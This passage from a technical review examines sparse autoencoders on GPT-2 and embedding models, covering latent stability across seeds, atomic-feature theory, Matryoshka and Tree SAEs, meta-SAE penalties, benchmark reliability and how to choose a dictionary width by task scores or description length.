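In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, the latents that failed to reappear (unstable latents) fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Unstable latents often responded to fragments of words, such as "wr" or "Tro" at the start of a word. Stable latents more often responded to phrases or to the role of a word in a sentence.

Unstable latents also mattered less individually. Removing them had little effect on reconstruction or next-token prediction, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to allow for how rarely the unstable ones fired. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also argues that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

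The unstable latents still had structure. As a group, they were concentrated in a smaller part of the 768-dimensional space than the stable latents were, and this part was similar across seeds. The SAEs seemed to divide the same region into different directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data. They created 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 with unrestricted directions and 20 confined to one plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the SAEs partly recovered the shared plane. Unstable latents in GPT-2 may not all arise this way. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) links a latent's stability to how crowded its neighbourhood is.

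If GPT-2 uses such a region as a whole, there could be a unique account of the model without a unique list of individual directions.

### How much does agreement prove?

SAEs trained from different seeds can disagree even when a true list of features exists. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with only 80 features. The SAEs recovered the true features well, with an average similarity of 0.95, but the PW-MCC between runs was only 0.77. With twice as many latents as features, each SAE could use its extra latents differently.

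Agreement also doesn't show that SAEs have found the true list of features, because changing the seed can't reveal a bias that every run shares. Two wide SAEs could both learn the nine combinations of colour and shape instead of the six simple features. They would agree perfectly, because the same sparsity penalty favoured the same combinations in both. Similarly, two SAEs could both learn a latent for words starting with S that doesn't fire on "short".

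But the bias of SAE training does not explain all the agreement. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Very few of the latents in these SAEs were stable across seeds, although automated tests still gave many of the latents high interpretability scores. The stable latents in the ordinary GPT-2 SAEs therefore depend on something the model learned, even if SAE training affects how they divide it up.

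The 0.7 threshold can also hide differences. Suppose two SAEs each cover a circle with eight evenly spaced latents, but one set is rotated by half a step. The two sets share no directions, yet every latent has a match with a similarity of 0.92. A 94% match rate is therefore compatible with many small differences, and the other 6% would be about 2,900 latents in an SAE of 49,152.

For GPT-2 small, the 94% figure is good evidence that L1 training at a given width produces largely the same dictionary each time. It doesn't show that the dictionary is unique, because equally good dictionaries trained differently might not agree. A stricter test would compare L1 and TopK SAEs of the same width on the same activations. Repeatability also gives no reason to prefer one width's list over another's if each width reliably produces its own dictionary.

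## Can larger dictionaries or different training recover stable atomic features?

If each width reliably produces its own dictionary, one could look for a canonical list by keeping only the latents that every wider dictionary also contains. Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this idea and made the strongest case so far that atomic features exist. They argue that wider dictionaries mostly add to the features found by narrower ones, and that splitting is temporary because the lost general features return in a wide enough dictionary with enough active latents. Other researchers have tried to get more stable or simpler latents by changing how they train the SAE.

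### What the atomic theory assumes

The theory starts from one postulate. A model's representation f(x) of a text x is exactly

f(x) = A z(x)

The M columns of A are the atomic directions, each of length 1. The list z(x) gives the strength of each atomic feature in x. No strength is negative, and at most K are above zero for any one text. Weighted combinations of up to 2K atomic directions must not come close to cancelling out, so two different sparse lists can't produce the same vector.

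The ban on cancelling allows at most two atoms in the same plane, because any three directions in a plane cancel out with suitable weights. This rules out a ring of atoms for the days of the week. Peng and colleagues reply that features can trace out a curve because their activations are correlated, even if their directions are unrelated.

Their uniqueness theorem compares A with any other dictionary that meets the same condition and also reproduces every representation exactly. It assumes rich data, in which every set of K atoms occurs together with freely varying strengths. Under that assumption:

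- No competing dictionary can manage with fewer than K active latents.
- A competitor with M latents and at most K active is A itself, apart from the order of its entries.
- A competitor with fewer than M latents needs at least 2K active latents on some inputs.

When colour and shape have equal strength in the coloured-shapes example, the nine combined latents reproduce every object exactly with fewer active latents than the six simple ones. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires richer data. In the example, no object is both blue and red, and the strengths of "blue" and "square" never vary separately. But many features of real text also exclude one another.

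The ban on cancelling also rules out a dictionary that contains "blue", "square" and "blue square" together, because the third is a combination of the other two. SAE training doesn't impose this rule, and under an L1 penalty, a dictionary with all three can have a lower loss than one with only "blue" and "square".

### The recovery principle

A real SAE is usually too small to hold every atom, and it never reconstructs perfectly. The recovery principle extends the theory to this case. It concerns a dictionary of m latents, with at most K active, whose squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible. Such a dictionary recovers atom i if

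p_i ≥ C × T(m)

Here p_i is the share of inputs in which atom i is active, and T(m) is the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. The constant C doesn't depend on m or M. As the dictionary widens, T(m) falls and rarer atoms qualify.

The data must again be varied enough, but the requirements are milder. For any two atoms, each must sometimes appear without the other, and the strengths of the active atoms must cover the whole range of combinations.

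The guarantee is numerically weak. Suppose an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, so that the tenth most common atom is a hundredth as frequent as the first. Even if C is as low as 1, the principle then guarantees only about the √m most common atoms, or 64 for a dictionary of 4,096 latents. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share. The theory therefore predicts that some features will persist as dictionaries widen, but it gives no useful estimate of how many.

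Another theorem covers hierarchies, in which a child feature never appears without its parent. The directions are no longer unique in this case, but a wide enough dictionary still has a latent that fires when the parent is present and one for each child that fires when that child is present. This seems to conflict with feature absorption.

The difference comes from the assumptions about strength and sparsity. If "short" and "starts with S" always have equal strength, one latent along their sum reproduces both exactly, and the general latent can stay off. If the two strengths vary independently between 0 and 1, that single latent leaves an average squared error of 1/12, which separate latents would remove. The theorem assumes that strengths vary independently. Its objective also has no L1 penalty, so using two latents instead of one is not penalized as long as the number of active latents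 stays within K.

Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and published machine-checked proofs. The more serious doubt is whether real models satisfy the theorems' assumptions.

### Which directions persisted

They tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which has 3,072 or 4,096 numbers in these models. They embedded about 90 million texts and trained TopK SAEs of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072. The number of active latents rose with width, from 32 in the narrowest SAEs to 128 in the two widest.

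A direction counted as persistent if it matched a latent in every wider SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Matching was one-to-one, so two narrow latents could not match the same latent in a wider SAE. The last two columns give the results after the team retrained the narrower SAE with 128 active latents and compared it with the same wider SAEs.

| Width | Active latents | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Gemini, retrained with 128 active | Nemotron, retrained with 128 active |
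|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 58.7% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 39.3% | 41.5% |

About 70% of the directions at width 4,096 therefore remained after five further doublings in width. This is evidence against the view that widening a dictionary keeps splitting its latents into finer ones. Matching latents by when they fire instead of by direction gave 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron.

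Persistent features also tended to be more common, as the theory predicts. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent feature was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one between 80% and 92% of the time.

Persistence was lower at 32,768, even though those latents needed matches in only two wider SAEs. Much of this seems to be ordinary variation between training runs. When the team changed only the seed of the Gemini SAE, 54.5% of its directions had a match, so 48.5% is not far below what retraining at the same width would give.

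The 512-latent Gemini SAE shows the reverse pattern. Changing the seed preserved 91.8% of its directions, but about 41% had no match in at least one wider SAE. The theory would explain many of these unmatched directions as mixtures of several atoms, which Peng and colleagues call molecules.

For example, one latent in the 4,096-wide Gemini SAE fires on the word "transform", mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. The widest SAE has a separate latent for each.

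The team also compared five SAEs trained on different data, each with 16,384 latents. Two were trained on collections with and without Wikipedia text, two on a random division of the same collections, and the fifth on the full mixture. Between any two SAEs, 26% to 59% of directions matched. Of the principal components fitted to the same data, at most 15% matched, and usually about 1%.

Principal components are an easy baseline to beat because they can rotate freely whenever two of them explain similar amounts of variance. The share of SAE directions that did not match, 41% to 74%, is more informative. Some of these directions may be atoms that are common in one collection and rare in the other, which the theory allows. Others may be artefacts of training, and the overlap figures are not enough to distinguish the two.

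### A parent feature that came back

The most distinctive prediction is that if a general feature is an atom and is lost to splitting at one dictionary width, it should reappear at a greater width.

Peng and colleagues tested this on features with known labels: the first letters of 200,000 English words, the countries and continents of 69,182 cities, and the biological classification of 123,495 species. For each category, they chose the single best latent using half the data and measured its F1 score on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score across categories was highest at a dictionary width of 65,536 or 131,072.

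The loss and return are clearest in words beginning with "a". For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of words on which the best "a" latent fired.

| Width | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a dictionary width of 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of those words in place of the general "a" latent, and their directions included part of the "a" direction. At a width of 131,072, the general latent fired on nearly all of those words again, and the specific latents remained.

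A simple example suggests why this might happen. Suppose a model has atomic features for "pet", "dog" and "cat". A dictionary with one latent will learn mostly "pet". With two latents, it does best by learning "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent fires on all pets. With three, it can represent "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately, provided that two latents can be active on the same text.

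When the team gave the narrower SAEs 128 active latents, the same number as the widest, the dip disappeared. They suggest that having too few active latents may be the main cause of splitting. If they are right, a study that widens a dictionary while keeping the number of active latents almost constant will tend to exaggerate splitting.

However, the same change made persistence worse in five of the six comparisons in the earlier table. Evidently, a sparsity level that keeps parents intact does not always keep directions stable across widths. The comparison is imperfect because many of the wider SAEs still had only 32 or 64 active latents and so no longer matched the retrained SAEs in sparsity. A full series with 128 active latents at every width would be a cleaner test.

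The persistence results also don't show that the widest SAE contains atoms. When Peng and colleagues break narrow latents into parts, they use the latents of the 131,072-wide SAE as stand-ins for atoms, so each of those latents counts as a single part by construction. A still wider SAE might break some of them down. The best evidence that they are simpler comes from the directions for different two-letter beginnings. The median cosine similarity between these directions fell from 0.144 in the 32,768-wide SAE to 0.008 in the widest, where they no longer seemed to share a common "a" component.

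### How far does this reach the GPT-2 series?

Peng and colleagues decompose text embeddings and leave the residual stream to future work, so their results don't directly contradict those of Leask and colleagues on GPT-2's residual stream. An embedding has to summarise a whole text, while a residual-stream vector belongs to one token and also carries information for predicting the next one, so results for one don't necessarily hold for the other.

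The SAEs also differ, because Bloom trained the GPT-2 series with an L1 penalty, which the recovery principle doesn't include. An L1 penalty favors merging two features that vary separately, whatever the dictionary's width, while a TopK SAE with enough active latents gains little from merging them. A wider GPT-2 dictionary might therefore keep its compounds even if the same theory of atoms were true of GPT-2.

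Sparsity is the most obvious possible explanation for the disagreement. In the embedding experiments, the number of active latents rose fourfold across the range of widths, while in the GPT-2 series it stayed between 42 and 44 from a width of 3,072 upwards. If so, the wide GPT-2 SAEs were too sparse, and more active latents would undo their splits.

This is an inference, and nobody has tested it on the GPT-2 series. The right number of active latents depends on K, which is unknown for GPT-2. The raw counts are also a poor guide because the vectors differ in size. 44 active latents is 5.7% of 768 dimensions, while 128 is 4.2% of 3,072. A whole text may also contain more features than a single token.

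The widest GPT-2 SAE has three general weekday latents as well as the single-day ones. This is a small hint in the theory's favour, because it looks like a parent alongside its children. But the theory predicts one parent and has no obvious explanation for three.

The Einstein latent is harder to interpret. It comes from a dictionary of 49,152 latents, yet the meta-SAE still found parts that it shares with many other latents. A defender of the theory can call it a molecule and attribute it to the sparsity setting. But that reply could explain away almost any compound latent, because one can always suppose that the dictionary needed more latents or more of them active at once. The reply can be tested only by raising both and checking whether the shared parts separate.

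One could run such a test by training TopK SAEs on the residual stream entering layer 8 of GPT-2 small, at several widths and with 32 to 256 active latents. If the atomic theory applies, some range of sparsity should give latents that persist across widths, general latents that fire throughout their category, and decoder directions that a meta-SAE can't compress much. One could already measure persistence in the existing series by matching each narrow SAE's directions against those of all the wider SAEs. The 57% match rate across the first doubling instead measures the share of the wider dictionary's latents that have a counterpart in the narrower one.

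Even if GPT-2 behaved like the embedding models, roughly 30% of the directions at width 4,096 would not persist. Every dictionary in the study contained some features that did not persist. The results suggest that each dictionary has a stable core of features, but a researcher would need several dictionaries to find it.

### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE builds several widths into one dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* puts the latents in a fixed order and requires the first few thousand to reconstruct the activation by themselves. Progressively larger groups, each containing the previous one, must do the same, up to the full dictionary.

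For nested sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, the main part of the loss is

L(x) = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

Here x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from only the first mᵢ latents. A further term helps revive dead latents. The main experiments used nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents.

To see how this discourages absorption, suppose that "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions and that both have strength 1 on the token "short". Suppose also that there are two nested dictionaries, with the "starts with S" latent in the inner one and the "short" latent only in the outer one.

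If both latents fire, the inner reconstruction misses only the "short" part and has a squared error of 1. The full reconstruction has no error, so the total is 1. If the "short" latent absorbs the general feature and the general latent stays off, the full reconstruction is still perfect, but the inner dictionary reconstructs nothing and has an error of 2. An ordinary SAE is trained only on the full reconstruction, so it benefits from absorption, which gives the same reconstruction with one active latent instead of two.

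This protection is incomplete because two latents that enter at the same nested size appear in the same reconstructions, so training can still favour absorption between them. Another version of the method draws the nested sizes at random for each batch, which would sometimes separate any two latents, but the fixed sizes scored slightly better on Gemma 2 2B. The inner dictionary is also narrow and has to reconstruct the input on its own, so it should be prone to feature hedging.

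In a model trained on simple children's stories, a 300-latent SAE had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In a 1,000-latent SAE, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a general latent that had no such exceptions and specific latents for "Lily" and "Sue".

The team then compared Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, using the first-letter task that Chanin and colleagues had designed to detect absorption. With an average of 40 active latents, the results were:

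| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Absorption fell substantially, while reconstruction worsened by only two percentage points. When more latents were active, the language model's predictions were about as good with either type of SAE. Training with five nested sizes took roughly 50% longer.

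Matryoshka latents also overlapped less than BatchTopK latents: their average cosine similarity to the nearest neighbour in the same dictionary was considerably lower. This fits the meta-SAE test, in which Matryoshka directions were harder to compress but still shared a good deal of structure.

These results weaken the case that splitting and absorption in GPT-2 show what the model's features are like, because much of both effects disappears when the SAE's training loss changes and the language model stays the same. The results still don't give a canonical list, because a researcher now has to choose a series of nested sizes instead of one width, and those sizes influence which features the SAE learns as general. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also warns that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

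### Parents and children in a tree

Matryoshka training encourages general and specific latents to coexist but doesn't link the specific latents to the general ones. *Tree SAE* builds those links into the dictionary. It arranges latents in two or four layers and attaches each specific latent to a parent, or to the root of the tree if it has none. A child can be active only when its parent is. Much as in a Matryoshka SAE, the loss trains each layer to reconstruct the activation together with the layers above it. Training also periodically gives dead children new parents.

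The experiments used GPT-2 small, so they are more relevant to the width series than those on Gemma, although they decomposed layer 5 rather than the input to layer 8. With 24,000 latents and between 32 and 80 active, Tree and Matryoshka SAEs both had much less splitting and absorption than an ordinary TopK SAE. Tree SAEs reconstructed the activations better than the other two, but their main drawback was a high number of dead latents.

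Two latents firing together is poor evidence that one is the parent of the other. For example, one latent fired mainly on times, such as "today" and "morning", but was also weakly active whenever another latent fired on political words, such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The usual test, which checks only for firing together, would make the political latent a child of the time latent. *Tree SAE* therefore also requires the decoder directions of both latents to point towards the child concept.

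This is a reason to be cautious about another result from the embedding models. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent-child pairs in their widest Gemini SAE, including chains such as music, jazz and John Coltrane. They selected pairs by how often the latents fired together. Their rules exclude very weak activations and require the overlap to be well above chance, which should remove some false pairs. But the rules don't take the latents' directions into account.

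A tree also can't represent latents with several parents, such as those Leask and colleagues found in GPT-2. In a Tree SAE, a "blue square" latent could sit under "blue" or "square", but not both.

### Penalising latents that decompose

Levinson attacks the problem of compound latents directly, by training an SAE and a meta-SAE at the same time. The meta-SAE tries to rebuild the main SAE's decoder directions from a small set of shared parts, and the main SAE pays a penalty for every direction that is easy to rebuild. For latent i, with decoder direction dᵢ and meta-SAE reconstruction d̂ᵢ, the penalty is

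pᵢ = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

The main SAE's loss is its usual loss plus λ₂ times the average of pᵢ. The constant σ² controls how quickly the penalty fades as the reconstruction gets worse.

With σ² = 1, a direction that the meta-SAE rebuilds perfectly has a penalty of 1. For a direction of length 1, a squared error of 0.45 gives a penalty of 0.64, and a squared error of 1 (complete failure) gives 0.37. Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE, with the meta-SAE frozen, and five steps for the meta-SAE.

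The main experiment used layer 20 of GPT-2 large, a 36-layer relative of GPT-2 small. The SAE had 20,480 latents, 64 of them active on average, and the meta-SAE had 1,800. Levinson tried nine combinations of λ₂ and σ² and selected λ₂ = 0.3 and σ² = 1. Compared with an SAE trained without the penalty:

- The average co-occurrence between latents fell by 7.5%.
- The average interpretability score rose by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248.
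- The squared reconstruction error rose by 9.3%.
- The increase in the language model's prediction loss was 3.1%, up from 2.5%.

Co-occurrence is the average absolute correlation between the on-off patterns of pairs of latents. The interpretability score measures how well another language model can use a description of a latent to tell real examples from altered ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

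The percentage gains are less convincing than they look. The average interpretability score rose with the penalty, but when Levinson paired each latent with its counterpart in the ordinary SAE, the latent trained with the penalty scored higher in only 51.6% of pairs.

The co-occurrence result also depends on the baseline. The ordinary SAE used for comparison had an average correlation of 0.00227, but Levinson reports about 0.00215 for four other SAEs trained without the penalty, with very little variation between them. Against those four, the reduction would be about 2.3%. The baselines might differ for some other reason, such as a change in how he measured correlation, but the published figures don't show why.

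A stronger penalty doesn't steadily increase the benefit either, although the paper says it does. At λ₂ = 1, co-occurrence was 2.6% to 3.8% higher than in the baseline, and reconstruction was much worse.

An ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "let". With the penalty, three latents covered its use in suggestions ("Let's go"), in moving to a new topic ("Let me now turn to") and in giving permission. Levinson counts this as progress towards atomic latents. But in the original work on meta-SAEs, Bussmann and colleagues took a similar split of "talk" into grammatical roles as a sign that each narrower latent combined a word with a role. Whether splitting a word by its use makes latents more atomic depends on whether the model represents the uses separately, and neither result shows whether it does.

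Separating unrelated meanings is a clearer improvement. One latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B responded to both edible and browser cookies, but the penalised SAE had separate latents for them. The Gemma SAEs had not finished training, so Levinson treats those results as preliminary.

The most direct test would be to train a fresh meta-SAE on each finished dictionary and compare how much of the decoder directions each meta-SAE explains. Levinson doesn't report this comparison, so the main SAE might have learned only to avoid the parts that one particular meta-SAE was using at the time.

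### Looking for units in the weights

All of these methods search for units in a model's activations, while parameter decomposition searches for them in the weights. It writes the weights as a sum of components and is designed to make only a few of them matter for any given input. Each unit is then a piece of the computation rather than a direction in the activations it produces.

Parameter decomposition, which divides up a model's weights instead of its activations, could in principle show whether GPT-2 computes the German component of "Einstein" separately or has learned a single response to the name. The weights responsible would differ between the two cases even if the activations were the same. But the method still needs a rule for when one component should count as two, so it doesn't by itself remove the choice of how finely to divide the model.

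## Which width works best in practice?

Anyone who uses an SAE has to pick a width, whether or not any width is canonical, and measuring performance on a task might show which one to use. Leask and colleagues tested this on the GPT-2 series with two tasks, sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation.

### Predicting a property from one latent or 50

Sparse probing measures how well a few latents predict a known property of a text, such as its language or whether a product review is positive. Researchers usually pick the latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the property. They then train a logistic regression, a simple yes-or-no classifier, on those latents alone and measure its accuracy on new texts.

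Leask and colleagues ran the test on eight datasets, using either the single best latent or the best 50. With one latent, accuracy did not simply rise or fall with width. The pattern differed between datasets, so the test does not show that any one width is best in general.

Feature splitting could produce this result. Suppose half the texts in a dataset are French, and a wide SAE has five French latents, each active on a different fifth of the French texts. A probe on one of them correctly classifies 20% of the French texts and all of the non-French texts, for an accuracy of 60%. A probe on a narrow SAE's single French latent would score 100%. If the property were Canadian French instead, that latent would be too broad, but one of the wide SAE's five might fit well. The best width for a one-latent probe therefore depends partly on how specific the property is.

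A probe on 50 latents can combine the latents that a concept is split across, so it shows whether the dictionary contains the information, but not whether any single latent represents it. The comparison across widths is also uneven, because 50 latents are 6.5% of the narrowest dictionary and 0.05% of the widest.

### Removing one concept and sparing the others

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether one can remove a concept's latents without damaging other concepts. It needs a dataset with several classes, such as biographies of people in different professions. Researchers train a separate probe on the model's activations for each class. They then give every latent a relevance score for that class:

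(mean activation on the class − mean activation on other texts) × (d · P)

Here d is the latent's decoder direction and P is the probe's weight vector. A latent scores highly if it is more active on the class and pushes the probe towards "yes". The researchers set the highest-scoring latents to zero and measure the accuracy of every probe again. If A_ij is the accuracy of the probe for class j after they remove the latents for class i, the published formula is

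S_TPP = mean of A_ij where i = j − mean of A_ij where i ≠ j

Suppose every probe starts at 95% accuracy. Removing a class's own latents lowers its probe to 65%, and removing another class's latents lowers it to 93%. The formula gives 0.65 − 0.93 = −0.28. A higher score is supposed to mean better isolation, so the formula seems to have the wrong sign. With the sign reversed, the score is 0.28.

Leask and colleagues tested the GPT-2 dictionaries on two datasets, removing up to 50 latents. They found that the score generally fell as the dictionaries widened, though not at every step. If a higher score is better, the wider dictionaries were worse at isolating concepts. Splitting is again a likely reason. If a wide SAE spreads "nurse" over 200 latents, removing 50 of them leaves most of the concept.

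### Width in SAEBench

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared more than 200 SAEs of seven types on eight measures. They trained the SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M at widths of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and also evaluated Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million.

Wider SAEs did better on some measures, preserving more of the language model's ability to predict text and scoring higher on automated interpretability. In the interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini writes a description of a latent and then uses it to predict which of 14 passages activate the latent. Latents for more specific concepts may be easier to describe, so a higher score doesn't show that a dictionary divides concepts in a useful way.

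Other measures got worse as width increased. Feature absorption rose for every type of SAE, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Most types also became worse at spurious correlation removal (SCR). This test starts with a classifier trained on biased data. For example, every professor in the data might be male and every nurse female, so the classifier confuses gender with profession. Researchers then remove the latents most associated with gender and measure how much the classifier improves on balanced data. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, absorption, SCR and TPP all got worse at larger widths.

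Karvonen and colleagues considered whether SCR fell with width only because they removed the same number of latents at every width. They varied the number from 5 to 500 and report that SAEs without a hierarchy still got worse as width increased. But according to the caption of their plot, ReLU SAEs improved, as Matryoshka SAEs did. The GPT-2 width series consists of ReLU SAEs, so it is unclear whether the general decline applies to them.

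One-latent probing showed little difference between SAE widths or types. The highest scores came from ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents, more than 200 of them active per token. These SAEs are much less sparse than any in the GPT-2 series.

The size of the language model matters too. Measures based on human-labelled concepts gave substantially different patterns on Pythia-160M than on Gemma. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that small models represent professions, demographics and spelling less well. GPT-2 small is about the same size as Pythia-160M, so its probing and TPP results may partly reflect weak representations in the model. As in the GPT-2 series, the widest SAEs were also trained on no more text than the narrowest.

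### How reliable are these scores?

David Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, later audited six of its tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. He used the spread of the scores to calculate how far apart scores from two single runs must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

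| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.039 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |

With 50 latents removed, two TPP scores would have to differ by almost as much as the average score before we could distinguish the difference from noise. The noise may be different for GPT-2, but the uneven steps in the decline of its scores could easily be due to chance.

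TPP has other problems besides noise. When Chanin removed 50 or more latents, the score fell as an SAE trained, as if an untrained SAE were better. He also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. With 10 latents removed, TPP barely correlated with how well an SAE had recovered those features. On SCR, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends against both tests. The decline in TPP on GPT-2 is therefore poor evidence that narrow dictionaries are better at isolating concepts.

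Sparse probing did better. On the artificial data, one-latent accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.70 with feature recovery when the SAE was wide enough to include the feature. The most reliable test was sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. But Chanin did not compare widths, and he left the absorption measure out of the audit because it tests for one specific fault.

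He also trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each. On several tests, including ordinary one-latent probing, a different SAE scored best for each seed. The best width in the GPT-2 series, which has only one SAE per width, could also change with the seed.

### The shortest description

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes a way to choose a dictionary without reference to a task. It treats an SAE as a code for sending a model's activations. Under the principle of minimum description length (MDL), the best dictionary among those with the same reconstruction error is the one that needs the fewest bits.

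The sender has to transmit the decoder once and a list of active latents for every token. Ayonrinde and colleagues don't count the decoder because, with enough data, it adds a negligible number of bits per token. For the widest GPT-2 SAE, sending every decoder weight at 7 bits would add less than 2 bits per token over 300 million tokens.

For the list of latents, an approximate upper limit on the number of bits per token is

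L0 × (B + log₂ D)

B is the number of bits used for each activation, and D is the dictionary width. Identifying one latent among D takes log₂ D bits, so doubling the width adds one bit for every active latent. These extra bits are worthwhile only if the wider dictionary reaches the same error with fewer active latents.

The paper's only GPT-2 example is an SAE from Bloom's earlier release, with about 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. At 7 bits per activation, its description length is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 coordinates of the activation at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. The SAE's code is shorter but loses information, since it explains only 93% of the variance.

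*Interpretability as Compression* also considers an extreme dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, and gives its code length as 13,993 bits. A reader of the blog version could not reproduce this figure. The team replied that they had multiplied the roughly 1,999 bits needed to identify a sequence by 7, whereas the formula adds 7 bits, which gives about 2,006. The ordinary SAE still has the shorter code, but by much less.

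These examples don't show which width is best for GPT-2, because the team searched for an optimum only on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with different widths and sparsities but about the same error. Narrow dictionaries with many active latents learned small fragments of digits, while very wide and sparse ones learned something close to whole digits from the training data. The dictionary that gave the shortest description was in between, and its latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share.

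### Does the shortest description depend on other choices?

The MNIST optimum applies to a mean squared error of 0.0150 and about 5 bits of precision per activation. According to the blog version, the result depends on the permitted error and the dataset, and finding the best settings at other error levels is left to future work.

Precision also affects the choice of width. Suppose doubling the width of an SAE with 24,576 latents reduces L0 by 5% at the same error. By the formula, the wider SAE has the shorter description at 7 bits per activation, where it needs a reduction of only 4.4%. At 3 bits, it would need a reduction of 5.4%, so the narrower SAE would have the shorter description. Ayonrinde and colleagues limit the choice of precision by lowering it until rounding increases the error too much, but someone still has to decide how much error is acceptable.

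The GPT-2 width series can't be used to find an optimal width because its SAEs have different reconstruction errors. At 7 bits, the formula gives 584 bits per token for the narrowest SAE and 1,035 for the widest. The narrowest has the shortest description, but its MSE is more than twice that of the widest.

Choosing between SAEs by MDL can avoid some unnecessary splitting. Suppose two on-off features each occur independently in a quarter of inputs. An SAE could use one latent for each feature, or three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-latent version has a lower L0 (0.44 compared with 0.50), but it needs more bits per input (1.73 compared with 1.62) when the code accounts for how often each latent fires. The two-latent version is therefore better by MDL. If each feature still occurred in a quarter of inputs but they occurred together in 20%, the three-latent version would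 need only 1.29 bits and would be better.

A short description doesn't necessarily use atomic latents, though. In the coloured-shapes example, with every combination equally common and no variation in strength, the six simple latents need 5.5 bits per object and the nine combined ones need 4.5. The code treats each latent as independent, so it can't save bits from the fact that an object has only one colour. MDL therefore favours the combined latents here, as the sparsity penalty does.

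### Trying several widths

Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try SAEs of several widths and use the one that best suits their task. They acknowledge that their methods don't identify the best width for a given task.

The advice is practical when a task has a reliable score. For example, someone who wants to detect French text can test all eight GPT-2 dictionaries on labelled examples. The final accuracy should be measured on examples that were not used to choose the width. If all eight dictionaries were equally accurate, but each score had independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.009, as one-latent probing did in Chanin's audit, the highest score would be about 1.3 percentage points too high on average.

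Many scores also depend strongly on sparsity, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing SAEs at L0 values from 20 to 200. They found no value that was best for every task, but suggest 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise. All eight GPT-2 SAEs have an L0 below that range, so the best width among them might not be the best at a more suitable sparsity.

The comparison should include methods that don't use an SAE, since Karvonen and colleagues report that such baselines outperform SAEs on several of their tasks. If an ordinary probe on the model's activations detects French more accurately than an SAE of the best-scoring width, the probe may be the better choice for that task.

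Open-ended work, such as looking for unexpected features in a model, may have no labelled examples to score. Combining general benchmarks into one number doesn't solve this because the weight given to each benchmark would be arbitrary, as Karvonen and colleagues point out. A researcher can still inspect several widths, using narrow dictionaries for broad patterns and wide ones for rare or specific cases, but has to judge which distinctions matter.
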